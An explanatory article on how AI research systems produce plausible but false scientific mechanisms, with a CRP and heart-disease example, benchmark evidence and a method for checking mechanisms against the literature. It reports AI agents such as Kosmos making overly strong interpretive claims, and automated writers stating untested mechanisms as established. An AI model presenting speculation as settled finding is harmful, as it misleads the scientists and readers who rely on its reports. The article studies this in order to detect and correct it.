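# Plausible but false scientific mechanisms generated by AI: how they arise and how to check them

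## What a scientific mechanism is and how AI systems come to invent false ones

A scientific mechanism is an account of the parts and causal steps by which something produces an effect. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth. The Earth gives off infrared radiation, which gases such as carbon dioxide absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. AI systems now write such accounts for findings in biology, chemistry and other sciences. Most of these systems are built on a language model, which learns to predict text and can therefore answer questions and write explanations. Some of their explanations have survived testing, while others read fluently and seem new but are wrong.

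A proposed mechanism is false if at least one of its essential causal steps does not occur. False mechanisms are hard to spot partly because the effects they explain may still be real. A new mechanism begins as a hypothesis, a claim proposed for testing before anyone knows whether it is true.

### Association, prediction and mechanism

The liver releases C-reactive protein (CRP) into the blood during inflammation. People with higher CRP levels also have more coronary heart disease. *The Association of C-Reactive Protein and CRP Genotype with Coronary Heart Disease* pooled five studies with 18,637 participants, 4,610 of whom had the disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of disease were 13% higher for each doubling of CRP. This is an association, which means that two things occur together more often than chance would produce. Further adjustment for social position, exercise, smoking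 and body mass reduced the figure to 7%, so a fair part of the link came from factors related to both CRP and heart disease.

A prediction can rest on an association alone. A doctor can use a high CRP reading to predict a higher risk of heart disease, and be right on average, without knowing what CRP does inside an artery. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that an AI model may predict well because it has captured the causal structure, a stable but unexplained correlation, or an accident of its training data. Testing the model on more data of the same sort may not show which of these it has captured.

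Proposing a mechanism commits a person to more than reporting an association or making a forecast does. Suppose someone proposes that CRP itself damages the artery wall, that fatty deposits then build up there, and that the deposits lead to heart attacks. If that is right, lowering CRP should lower the risk, which neither the association nor the forecast implies. Burgess, Foley and Zuber (2018), in *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, use CRP and heart disease to show how inferring a cause from an association can fail. A common cause, such as smoking, might raise both CRP and the risk of heart disease (confounding), or early, symptomless heart disease might raise CRP (reverse causation). All three explanations fit the association, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination.

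Genetics can help distinguish a cause of heart disease from a marker of it. People inherit variants of the CRP gene more or less at random, so carriers and non-carriers of a CRP-lowering variant resemble the two arms of a clinical trial. Each copy of one such variant lowers CRP by 0.169 standard deviations on average. If CRP caused heart disease, carriers should have less of it. Burgess and colleagues give an odds ratio for heart disease of 0.999 per copy (95% confidence interval 0.980 to 1.019), where 1 means no difference. CRP therefore looks like a marker of the disease, not a cause.

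Similar genetic studies suggested that the cause was one step upstream, in interleukin-6, a signalling protein that prompts the liver to make CRP. *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation* named the interleukin-6 receptor as the more likely cause. The drug company Novo Nordisk could test the idea in patients because it had an antibody, ziltivekimab, that neutralises interleukin-6. Campbell (2026) reports in *ZEUS* that, in 6,376 people with diseased arteries, chronic kidney disease and inflammation, the drug lowered interleukin-6 and CRP but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Novo Nordisk put the hazard ratio against placebo at 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). This does not rule out interleukin-6 as a cause, since a gene variant acts from birth and the drug was given to people who were already ill. Still, human researchers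 had proposed this mechanism carefully and with genetic evidence, and a large trial found no cardiovascular benefit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism as a set of parts that act and affect one another, organised so that they are responsible for whatever is to be explained. Philosophers in the area have broadly adopted this minimal definition. The organisation matters as much as the parts. For example, the true account and several false ones all include interleukin-6, CRP, an artery and a heart attack, and differ only in what acts on what, and when.

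In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of how hard it is for current AI to get from a pattern to the mechanism behind it. They took mechanisms from 244 published papers, turned each into equations, and used the equations to generate outcomes over 150 real datasets. They therefore knew the true mechanism behind every dataset, which was hidden from the systems they tested. Most of these systems were research agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and can search papers, analyse data or plan experiments. Each agent studied the data and wrote a hypothesis in ordinary prose. From that hypothesis alone, a separate language model worked out whether the outcome should rise, fall or stay the same in situations the agent had never seen.

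The best agent's hypotheses implied the right direction in 64.9% of the easy comparisons and 50.8% of the hard ones. A plain verbal description of the true mechanism, scored the same way, got 87.6% and 82.9%, and hypotheses swapped in from other tasks got just under 40%. Xie and colleagues classed a task as easy when a crude baseline, built from simple one-factor relationships in the visible data, got seven to nine comparisons in ten right, so the best agent did worse than the baseline on these tasks. This was partly because some runs produced no valid answer, which the researchers scored as if the hypothesis were blank. The agents also overlooked evidence in the data. When the researchers gave them ready-made summaries of the patterns, scores on a sample of 40 tasks rose by ten percentage points.

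### How a language model writes an explanation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, write that training on billions of words gives the model a vast store of associations among facts and phrases, along with patterns of human explanation, such as what tends to follow "because" and which forms of answer go with a scientific question.

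Many papers mention CRP, inflammation and heart disease close together. "CRP promotes plaque" and "CRP accompanies plaque" share nearly all their words, and both read well, but only the first would justify a drug against CRP. The literature now makes this distinction, so a current model will probably use the right verb. For a finding from last month, there is no such literature to draw on. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites early evidence consistent with this explanation. When questions concerned topics with broad scientific consensus, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references, a far lower rate than earlier studies had found. New mechanisms are, almost by definition, not yet part of that consensus.

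King writes that "linguistic plausibility is only weakly connected to truth." Two observations help explain why. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Developers train models to produce text that people find compelling, which rewards lovely explanations. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, adds that generative models capture short-range patterns better than long-range ones, so their outputs are often sound in each small part but flawed as a whole. A reader who checks a five-step causal chain sentence by sentence may therefore approve every sentence and miss that step three does not lead to step four.

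Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to reasoning. Floridi and colleagues argue that it does not. They say a model imitates abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, because its training text is full of abductions that people made. They acknowledge that other researchers think large models have an implicit picture of the world and some ability to reason within it. For judging a proposed mechanism, this dispute matters less than whether anything outside the text could have corrected the mechanism. Without outside evidence, even a perfect reasoner could not work out whether ziltivekimab prevents heart attacks, because the answer depended on what happened to 6,376 people. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model can validate its output when other systems support it, and a research agent with access to papers, data and instruments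 has that support.

### From a guess to a paper

In research systems that work in stages, a model first generates candidate hypotheses, often hundreds, from a question and some background reading, and the system then ranks them. In Google's Co-Scientist, for example, several agents debate biomedical hypotheses and refine the top-ranked ones. Many systems rank candidates with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. King warns that if both models learned from the same literature, they may share the same errors, in which case their agreement is little evidence that a hypothesis is correct.

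The next step is to check the ideas, which needs no new experiment. King wants modules independent of the generator to find the closest earlier work, restate each idea in a form that a computer can execute, test its logic and units, and derive what one would observe if it were true. They should reject any idea that no experiment could distinguish from its rivals. The remaining ideas are then tested in a laboratory or, for computational questions, in code. Finally, a model writes the paper. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, automated everything from the idea to the manuscript, as well as a simulated peer review, all on a computer.

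Some systems leave out stages, and the finished text may not reveal this. Errors can also enter at the final stage, when the system writes up the hypothesis. King cautions that an automated writer must not turn uncertainty into certainty, or association into causation, just to make the prose smoother. A hypothesis still worded with "may" after ranking and checking can become a statement of fact in the last draft.

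### Kinds of false mechanism

The crudest kind of false mechanism relies on an *invented component*, such as a receptor, particle or process that does not exist. These are easy to generate. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to produce plausible but verifiably false claims, and its made-up concepts include "non-local temporal coupling", a physics term that refers to nothing real. The fabrications were requested for testing other models, so they don't show how often models invent components unasked. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of molecules, can invent structure without being asked to. Rathkopf recounts that it can generate detailed structure in regions of a molecule that have none.

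*Real components joined by an unsupported step* are harder to notice. CRP and damaged arteries both exist, and the only fault is the claim that CRP does the damage. Good ideas can have the same form. In 1986 Don Swanson observed that one set of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while a separate set linked fish oil to thinner blood, and he proposed fish oil for Raynaud's patients. King, who tells the story, adds that large networks of published facts contain enormous numbers of such indirect connections, most of them scientifically meaningless.

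A mechanism may also have a *reversed direction of cause*. If early heart disease raises CRP, someone who writes that CRP causes heart disease has identified the right parts and a real causal link between them, but has the link backwards.

Another kind of false mechanism is the *real effect with the wrong explanation*. Burgess and colleagues mention clinical evidence that interleukin-1, another inflammatory signal, is a worthwhile target for heart drugs. CRP levels also respond to interleukin-1, so a researcher who credited such a drug's benefit to the change in CRP would be wrong about the mechanism even though the drug worked. Chacón Sartori found a similar problem when he had language models tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The settings' effects inside the processor are hard to observe, and the models often chose settings that worked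 but gave the wrong reason. They did better at choosing settings than at explaining them, by 31 percentage points. In a second task, where the relevant signals were easy to see, the models diagnosed problems well but chose poor remedies, and the gap was 30 points the other way. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only two tasks and have a wide margin of error, but they do show that success in practice is poor evidence for the explanation given with it.

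The last kind is *a story too vague to test*. "Chronic inflammation disturbs the balance of the vessel wall" specifies no direction, quantity or conditions. Strictly, it may contain no step definite enough to be false, but it belongs with the others because no result could count against it and it can pass for an explanation in a discussion section. Xie and colleagues designed their scoring with this in mind. The model that interprets a hypothesis spreads its probability over rise, fall and no change, so a vague hypothesis scores low, though a confident error scores even lower.

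### When a wrong conjecture does harm

Science has always relied on conjectures that often turn out to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper described it as conjecture followed by attempted refutation. On this view, a machine's bad guesses are acceptable as long as somebody tests them. Adam, a robot scientist that King's own group built to study yeast genes, worked this way. It started with competing hypotheses, most of which had to be wrong, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

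Rathkopf goes further and argues that a system that never produced strange outputs would be worse at science. He discusses a filter by Aithal and colleagues that discards outputs too far from a model's training data. On artificial test data, it removed 95% of hallucinations (plausible errors that a model itself produces). Rathkopf objects that on a real problem, an output that lies between known cases could be a mistake or a discovery, and the filter would discard both. According to him, the philosopher Eamon Duede draws the bolder conclusion that hallucination is hardly a worry, because AI only suggests ideas, which experiments alone can justify.

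That last step is too quick, and Rathkopf himself resists it. Biologists treat an AlphaFold structure as approximately true, rather than as a mere suggestion, and plan work around it. They have some justification, because the system's training penalised physically impossible shapes and each prediction comes with a confidence score that correlates with later experimental results. A language model's paragraph about a new disease pathway has no comparable backing unless someone supplies it, but readers may still treat it as approximately true. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone lead people to trust such text, but notes that the effect on readers still needs proper study.

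The opposing view is that hypotheses are much easier to generate than to test. A model can write one in seconds, but a single trial of one hypothesis about interleukin-6 involved more than six thousand patients. King, an enthusiast for automated science, says that many generated hypotheses are worthless and that selection matters as much as generation. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 generated mechanisms are true, and that a quick check passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Of 100 mechanisms, about 21 pass, and fewer than two of those are true. If the model generates 1,000, about 214 pass, 18 of them true, but a laboratory that can test only 20 will still find fewer than two. Without a better check, generating more mechanisms gives the laboratory more candidates but doesn't increase the number of true ones it finds. It also leaves more untested claims in circulation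 that someone could mistake for findings, and a claim repeated as fact against the best evidence is misinformation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first assumes testing and the second describes what happens when testing cannot keep up. An example from Rathkopf shows what they share. A website displays realistic photographs of cats generated by a model. The images are false as pictures of particular animals, because those cats do not exist, but accurate as pictures of what cats look like. The error therefore lies in what someone takes an image to be evidence of.

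There is nothing wrong with proposing a mechanism that turns out to be false. It was reasonable to propose that CRP causes heart disease, for example, and researchers learned something by finding that it probably does not. The harm begins when someone treats an untested mechanism as a tested one, or writes "shows" where the evidence only supports "suggests". An AI-written paper that presented an untested mechanism as established would mislead its readers even if the mechanism later turned out to be true.

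## How often AI-generated hypotheses turn out to be right

On tests that have something like an answer key, AI systems are right a little more than half the time. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kosmos* that experts found 57.9% of a research agent's interpretive statements accurate. In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested language models on biological relations published only after the models were trained, and the best model got 67% right. The best agent tested by Xie and colleagues scored in a similar range.

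The rate for a new mechanism is probably lower. In each of these tests, somebody had already narrowed the question by choosing a dataset or naming two things that might be related. The risk of error also grows with the number of steps in a mechanism. If each of five steps had an 85% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 44% of the time. However, the test results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

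### Interpretation goes wrong more often than analysis

Kosmos is a research agent from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad goal, and it works for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and reading. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites code or a publication.

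To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether each came from data analysis, from the literature or from an interpretation of the two together, which they call synthesis. Expert scientists, who did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in publications. The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement.

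| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |

The counts follow from the percentages, because only one way of dividing the 102 statements gives all three percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts.

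The last row matters most for judging mechanisms, because they usually appear in synthesis statements. One example is Kosmos's account of ageing in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found in mouse data that neurons there lose activity in a family of genes for flippases, enzymes that help keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. It combined this with a fact from the literature, that one of these fats prompts the brain's immune cells to engulf the cell when it is exposed on the outside. Its synthesis was that ageing neurons lose their flippases, expose the fat and become targets for removal.

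Mitchener and colleagues checked this in a second mouse dataset and found the same changes in gene activity, though weaker. They also found a comparable pattern in human brain tissue. But all of these datasets record only gene activity, not how much of the fat the neurons expose or whether immune cells then remove those neurons. The proposed mechanism depends on these causal steps, which could be wrong even if every statement about the data is right.

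In another run, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data. Kosmos found changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, in the brains of cooled mice, and proposed that the cells were recycling old nucleotides to save energy. It ruled out the rival explanation, that the cells were making new ones, because it found no strong correlation with the raw materials. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset contained only the amounts present at one time. Telling recycling from new production requires the rates at which the molecules form, so the rival explanation remained possible. They also report that independent evaluators found Kosmos prone to overly strong claims.

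The 57.9% is a rough figure because it comes from only 19 statements. Statements from the same report are also likely to share errors, so the real uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. The developers chose the reports, and the instructions for literature statements were lenient, since evaluators could mark one as supported if part of it had support and the rest was inconclusive. Still, the ordering makes sense. An expert or an agent can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but an agent has no comparable way to check whether a new interpretation is correct.

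According to Mitchener and colleagues, a typical discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong, and errors would probably be more common among the interpretive claims than the calculations.

### Predicting what later papers report

Experts had to judge the accuracy of Kosmos's statements one by one. Xiong and colleagues avoided this with TruthHypo, a test that checks hypotheses against later publications. They also built KnowHD, a tool that compares hypotheses with existing sources. TruthHypo is now mainly of historical interest because the strongest model it tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, but its design addresses two problems that any such test faces.

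If a model's training data contains the answer to a test question, the model can recall it instead of predicting it. Xiong and colleagues took their background knowledge and test questions from PubTator 3.0, a large database of relations between genes, chemicals and diseases reported in scientific articles. Relations from papers published before 2023 became background knowledge that the models could use. Relations from papers published from 2024 on became test questions if more than one article reported them and the background knowledge did not already link the same pair. All the models' training data predated 2024, so they could not simply recall these findings.

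A test made up only of real relations would also reward a model for always predicting a relation, so Xiong and colleagues added pairs with no relation in the database, which made up a third of the 2,024 questions. For a chemical and a gene, for example, the options were a positive relation, a negative one and none. Random guessing would score 33%, and always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would score 41%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored only 43.2%.

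Giving a model more background material does not guarantee a better hypothesis. GPT-4o scored 61.81% on its own, 62.15% when Xiong and colleagues supplied chains of known relations from the database, and 60.82% with relevant papers alone. Supplying both raised its score to 66.95% but lowered the small Llama model's score to 39.6%, perhaps because the smaller model could not reconcile the added text with what it had already learned.

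The models were better at detecting that two things were connected than at identifying how. This is a serious weakness when proposing mechanisms, because a model that correctly links a chemical, a gene and a disease can still recommend the wrong treatment. If the disease results from too much activity in the gene, a chemical that lowers the activity may help, but one that raises it may do harm.

TruthHypo's accuracy figures do not apply directly to ordinary research, partly because real relations are so common in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of real relations but also asserts one for 30% of unrelated pairs. In TruthHypo, where two thirds of the pairs are related, about 86% of the relations it asserted would be real. If only one pair in twenty were related, as might happen in a broad search for drug targets, the figure for the same model would fall to about 14%. The test can also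 understate accuracy, because a pair without a recorded relation may have one that nobody has discovered yet, and a model that predicted it correctly would be marked wrong.

### What scientists think of the hypotheses

TruthHypo requires a model to state how two given things are related. Researchers more often start with a puzzle and do not know which things belong in the answer. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models under those conditions and consulted the people who had posed the puzzles. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review), mostly in biology and medicine. They used a language model to extract the puzzle and background from each paper, and discarded cases in which this text came too close to the paper's own hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background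 alone.

Each author received five of these hypotheses for their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. 6,749 scientists took part, about 6% of those invited. After removing careless and incomplete responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, so the low response rate may not have biased the results much.

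The probability rating is a reader's opinion of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Nobody tested the hypotheses as part of the study, and a rating of 5 does not mean a 50% chance. Average ratings in every field were near the middle of the scale, so readers typically found the hypotheses neither absurd nor convincing.

Authors gave higher probability ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with software that gives two texts a score close to 1 if they have the same meaning. A rise of 0.1 in that score was associated with a probability rating about a third of a point higher and a novelty rating about a third of a point lower. The authors may have favoured familiar ideas, or they may have been drawing on their own results, since if their data supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was true. The survey cannot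 separate these explanations or show how authors would have rated the same ideas without knowing that they came from AI.

How probable a hypothesis seemed had more influence on whether a scientist wanted to pursue it than its novelty or feasibility. That is sensible when experiments are expensive, but it also means that the false mechanisms most likely to receive time and money are the ones experts find believable.

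Automated evaluators did not reproduce these opinions well. Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions and rating scale as the authors. The correlation between the models' ratings and the authors' never exceeded 0.35, so one set of ratings accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. The authors rated weak ideas harshly, while the models gave almost everything a score somewhat above the middle. In a separate comparison, two of the models rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' hypotheses 4.36. The models' ratings of probability and feasibility did not differ significantly between human and AI hypotheses.

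Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested newer models with HypoArena, a set of 988 cases from fields that include biomedicine, machine learning and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from finished papers and reports and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from what was left. Because a case can have several good answers, they did not mark any single one as correct. Instead, a model judge compared two submissions at a time on qualities such as insight and how well the given facts supported the hypotheses, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking. A high rank therefore means the judge tended to prefer a model's hypotheses, which may or may not be true.

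The comparisons also included the original hypothesis from each paper or report, unlabelled. The originals won 57.8% of their comparisons and came fourth overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which each won about 71%. In biomedicine they came sixth. The ranking is better evidence that leading models can write hypotheses that look as good as published ones than that they have better ideas than scientists. The original biomedical hypotheses came from published experimental studies, but nobody had tested the models' alternatives. Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to extract the original hypotheses and write them up, so the wording may have affected the result.

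Zhong and colleagues also had experts make 1,500 of the comparisons, to check whether they shared the judge's preferences. Across all fields, the judge and the experts ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 95% of pairs of models. Agreement was lowest in biomedicine, where many proposed mechanisms concern disease, with a tau of 0.53, or about 76% of pairs. Zhong and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise from the field's mix of disciplines.

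HypoArena shows how quickly this kind of quality can improve. The model Kimi K2.6 won 58.2% of its comparisons, while its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, won 9.2%. But a model that gets better at writing convincing hypotheses may not get better at finding true ones, and its preference ranking would rise either way.

### Hypotheses that nothing is there

Sometimes the right answer is that the expected effect does not exist, as is probably the case for CRP and heart disease. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect or relation. Nearly every statistical test includes one as a formality, so Bao and colleagues counted only "substantive nulls", where the researcher actually expects to find no effect or relation.

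Scientists seldom propose substantive nulls. Bao and colleagues found them in 0.8% of papers. All 26 models proposed them even less often, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4% of cases. The difference is less than one percentage point. But in 90.6% of the cases where a paper did propose a null, none of the models proposed one, although each had the same puzzle and was allowed as many hypotheses as the authors.

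One of the paper's examples concerns how the mix of views in people's social media feeds over a few months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix would not affect hostility, because hostility comes from stable identities that a feed cannot shift in that time. GPT-4o proposed that more opposing content would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 proposed that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones. Both AI hypotheses are reasonable and include a plausible mechanism, but they assume that there is an effect to explain.

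Bao and colleagues suggest that the models' habit of avoiding null hypotheses comes from their training data, since journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Later training to please users might also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. When the team compared three models with versions that had not yet had this training, two of the trained models proposed far fewer nulls and the third proposed slightly more. The wording of the request may also have played a part. The models were asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and a model that has learned what journals publish could take this as a reason to avoid nulls. Authors want to publish too, but they had preliminary results and experience that may have helped them predict null results.

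When a correlation is due to chance, a model that almost never proposes that there is no causal link will usually supply a mechanism anyway. Users can ask directly for the hypothesis that there is no causal link, although Bao and colleagues did not test whether this leads to better hypotheses.

If many researchers rely on such models, null results might become rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues looked for this by running a text classifier on the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. Over the whole period, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no statement of a null effect. This share had been falling, possibly because of reforms such as registering studies in advance, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more of the research involves AI.

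The timing is consistent with the idea that AI suppresses null hypotheses, but doesn't prove it. The analysis does not identify which authors used a language model, so it cannot compare users with non-users. The comparison between medicine and social science involves only two fields, which differ in many other ways. Other changes in research after 2022, such as the end of the surge in pandemic studies, could also have contributed. The classifier works from finished abstracts, and human annotators could not reliably tell from the wording whether a null statement had been a hypothesis or a result. A drop in null statements could therefore mean that researchers proposed fewer null hypotheses, found fewer null results, or mentioned fewer of either.

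To test whether polishing by AI could lower the proportion of null statements, Bao and colleagues had a language model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content. The proportion stayed the same, so polishing alone is an unlikely cause. They suggest that AI may lead researchers towards questions with large datasets, where non-significant results are rarer because the studies have more statistical power. In that case the literature would contain fewer null results even if models never avoided proposing them. Bao and colleagues call their analysis descriptive.

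### Ratings before and after the work

Expert ratings are opinions, but they would still be useful if they predicted how ideas turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas were methods for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and addressed problems such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. The study is therefore indirect evidence about scientific mechanisms.

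Forty-three researchers each received one randomly assigned idea on a topic they knew. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers did not know which kind they had. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the central method. They worked for 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Another group of 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

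Before the ideas were tested, experts rated the AI ideas 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Once results were available, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, at 4.78. The overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures used in both rounds of review.

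The human ideas had higher average scores after the work, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant on any measure, so we can't conclude that they were better. The difference becomes significant on several measures if one treats all 181 reviews as independent, but they aren't, because four or five of them describe the same project. The study does show that experts had overrated the AI ideas. For most measures, ratings before the work correlated only weakly with ratings after it. AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

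Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors when they reviewed experiments, which exposed weaknesses they had missed. A proposal can leave out awkward details, such as whether the method beats a sensible alternative. A smoothly written description of a mechanism could likewise leave out whether a protein is present in the right tissue at the right time. In another case, a participant found the idea so vague that they had to invent the method themselves, and Si and colleagues dropped the project.

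### What each kind of measure can show

The main advantage of ratings is that an expert can rate an open-ended hypothesis the day a model writes it. Experts can notice when a step contradicts known biology, and thousands of ratings can reveal patterns in a model's hypotheses that a single reader would miss. But Si and colleagues' results suggest that a high rating before testing is weak evidence that an AI idea will succeed. Experts learn more when they redo the work, as those who checked Kosmos did. Even then, they can settle claims about the data more firmly than explanations of the data.

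Held-out literature tests a model against findings it could not have read, and the score does not depend on how persuasively the model writes. However, such a test covers only questions that researchers later studied, and usually only answers that fit a simple label. TruthHypo, for example, gives full credit for correctly predicting that a chemical lowers a gene's activity, even if the model's reason is nonsense. Later papers can also be misleading. A test built from the genetic studies of heart disease would have given a model credit for naming interleukin-6 as a cause, a claim that the ziltivekimab trial later put in doubt.

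Carrying out an idea shows whether it works in practice, but this takes too long for most hypotheses. The 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours in total, and laboratory or clinical work can take far longer. Success also doesn't prove the explanation. Chacón Sartori found that language models chose good compiler settings for the wrong reasons. An experiment tests the mechanism as well as the effect only if its result depends on whether the mechanism is true.

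## Checking a proposed mechanism against the literature

A literature check takes hours or days, while an experiment can take months, so it makes sense to do the reading first. Reading can show that earlier work contradicts a step in a proposed mechanism, that nobody has tested a step, or that someone proposed the whole idea years ago, but it cannot show that an untested step occurs.

The check has five stages:

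1. Write the mechanism as separate claims, and note which of them the explanation cannot do without.
2. Search for sources on each claim, including sources that might contradict it.
3. Open every source and find the result that bears on the claim.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Search for earlier statements of the whole idea.

### Splitting a mechanism into claims

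A useful claim is narrow enough for a single source to support or contradict it. A useful causal claim has one cause, one effect and a direction. Kosmos's account of ageing in the entorhinal cortex, for example, splits into five claims. The marks in the table illustrate the case where a search finds no study of how much fat the ageing neurons expose or of what happens to them afterwards.

| Claim | Mark |
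|---|---|
| 1. Ageing neurons in the entorhinal cortex lose activity in their flippase genes. | Supported |
| 2. Flippases keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. | Supported |
| 3. The brain's immune cells engulf cells that expose one of these fats. | Supported |
| 4. The loss of flippase activity makes ageing neurons expose that fat. | Unsupported |
| 5. Immune cells then remove those neurons. | Unsupported |

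Claim 4 is the essential causal step, so if it is false, the explanation fails even if the first three claims are true. It is the easiest claim to miss because it may appear in a paragraph only as the word "so". A search on claim 4 should look for both support and contrary evidence, such as a study in which neurons lost some flippase activity but still kept the fat inside.

Reading the sources takes the most time, and people are tempted to skip it. A paper with a promising title may concern a different tissue or species, or report an association rather than the claimed cause. Sometimes the supporting sentence is in the introduction and cites an older paper, which the reader then has to check. Ten articles that all cite the same experiment count as one piece of support.

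"Contradicted" and "unsupported" need separate marks because they call for different responses. The genetic evidence contradicts the claim that CRP causes heart disease, because its narrow confidence interval makes more than a small effect unlikely. If a small study with a wide interval had found no difference, the claim would only have been unsupported. A researcher should usually drop a mechanism when good evidence contradicts an essential step, but an unsupported step may be one that nobody has studied.

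### How KnowHD automates the check

Xiong and colleagues built KnowHD to carry out most of this procedure without a human reader. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the separate claims in a hypothesis and in the reasoning that led to it.
2. For each claim, KnowHD searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and keeps up to eight passages. The ranking formula, BM25, favours passages that share words with the claim and gives rare words more weight than common ones.
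3. KnowHD also looks in the PubTator database for recorded relations between any two genes, chemicals or diseases that the claim mentions.
4. A language model reads this material and returns 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it does not.

The hypothesis then receives a groundedness score, which is the average of these ones and zeros:

**groundedness = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims**

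The flippase mechanism has three supported claims out of five, so its groundedness is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This score doesn't show that the essential step lacks support. Another mechanism could also score 0.6 because it lacked sources for two minor details, such as the age at which the change begins, but the evidence for it would be much stronger.

The score is also easy to inflate. Suppose the model adds five sourced textbook facts about cell membranes to its explanation. Groundedness rises to 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, although the case for claim 4 is no stronger. A long, well-referenced background section can mislead a human reader in the same way. It is safer to report the marks for the essential steps separately and treat the overall score as a rough guide.

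KnowHD scores a contradicted claim the same as one that nobody has studied, because the language model returns only 1 or 0. To find out which claims earlier work contradicts, a user has to read the retrieved passages or change the instruction to the model.

A checker can also miss support for a claim by looking in the wrong place. Xiong and colleagues scored hypotheses about chemicals and genes that GPT-4o-mini had written without outside material. The same hypotheses had an average groundedness of 45% when checked against the database alone, 67% against the literature alone, and 74% against both.

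### Whether better-grounded hypotheses are more often true

Xiong and colleagues tested KnowHD on TruthHypo, their benchmark of relations published after the models' training. Given both papers and database relations, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 60.96% of the questions about chemicals and genes. Accuracy rose to 72.77% among the hypotheses that KnowHD scored above 80% for groundedness, but more than a quarter of these were still wrong.

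They also had the model write five hypotheses for each question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. With both kinds of outside material, this method averaged 63.44% accuracy across the three types of question, compared with 59.93% for a single answer. Without outside material, it averaged 59.83%, slightly below the 61.86% for a majority vote among several answers.

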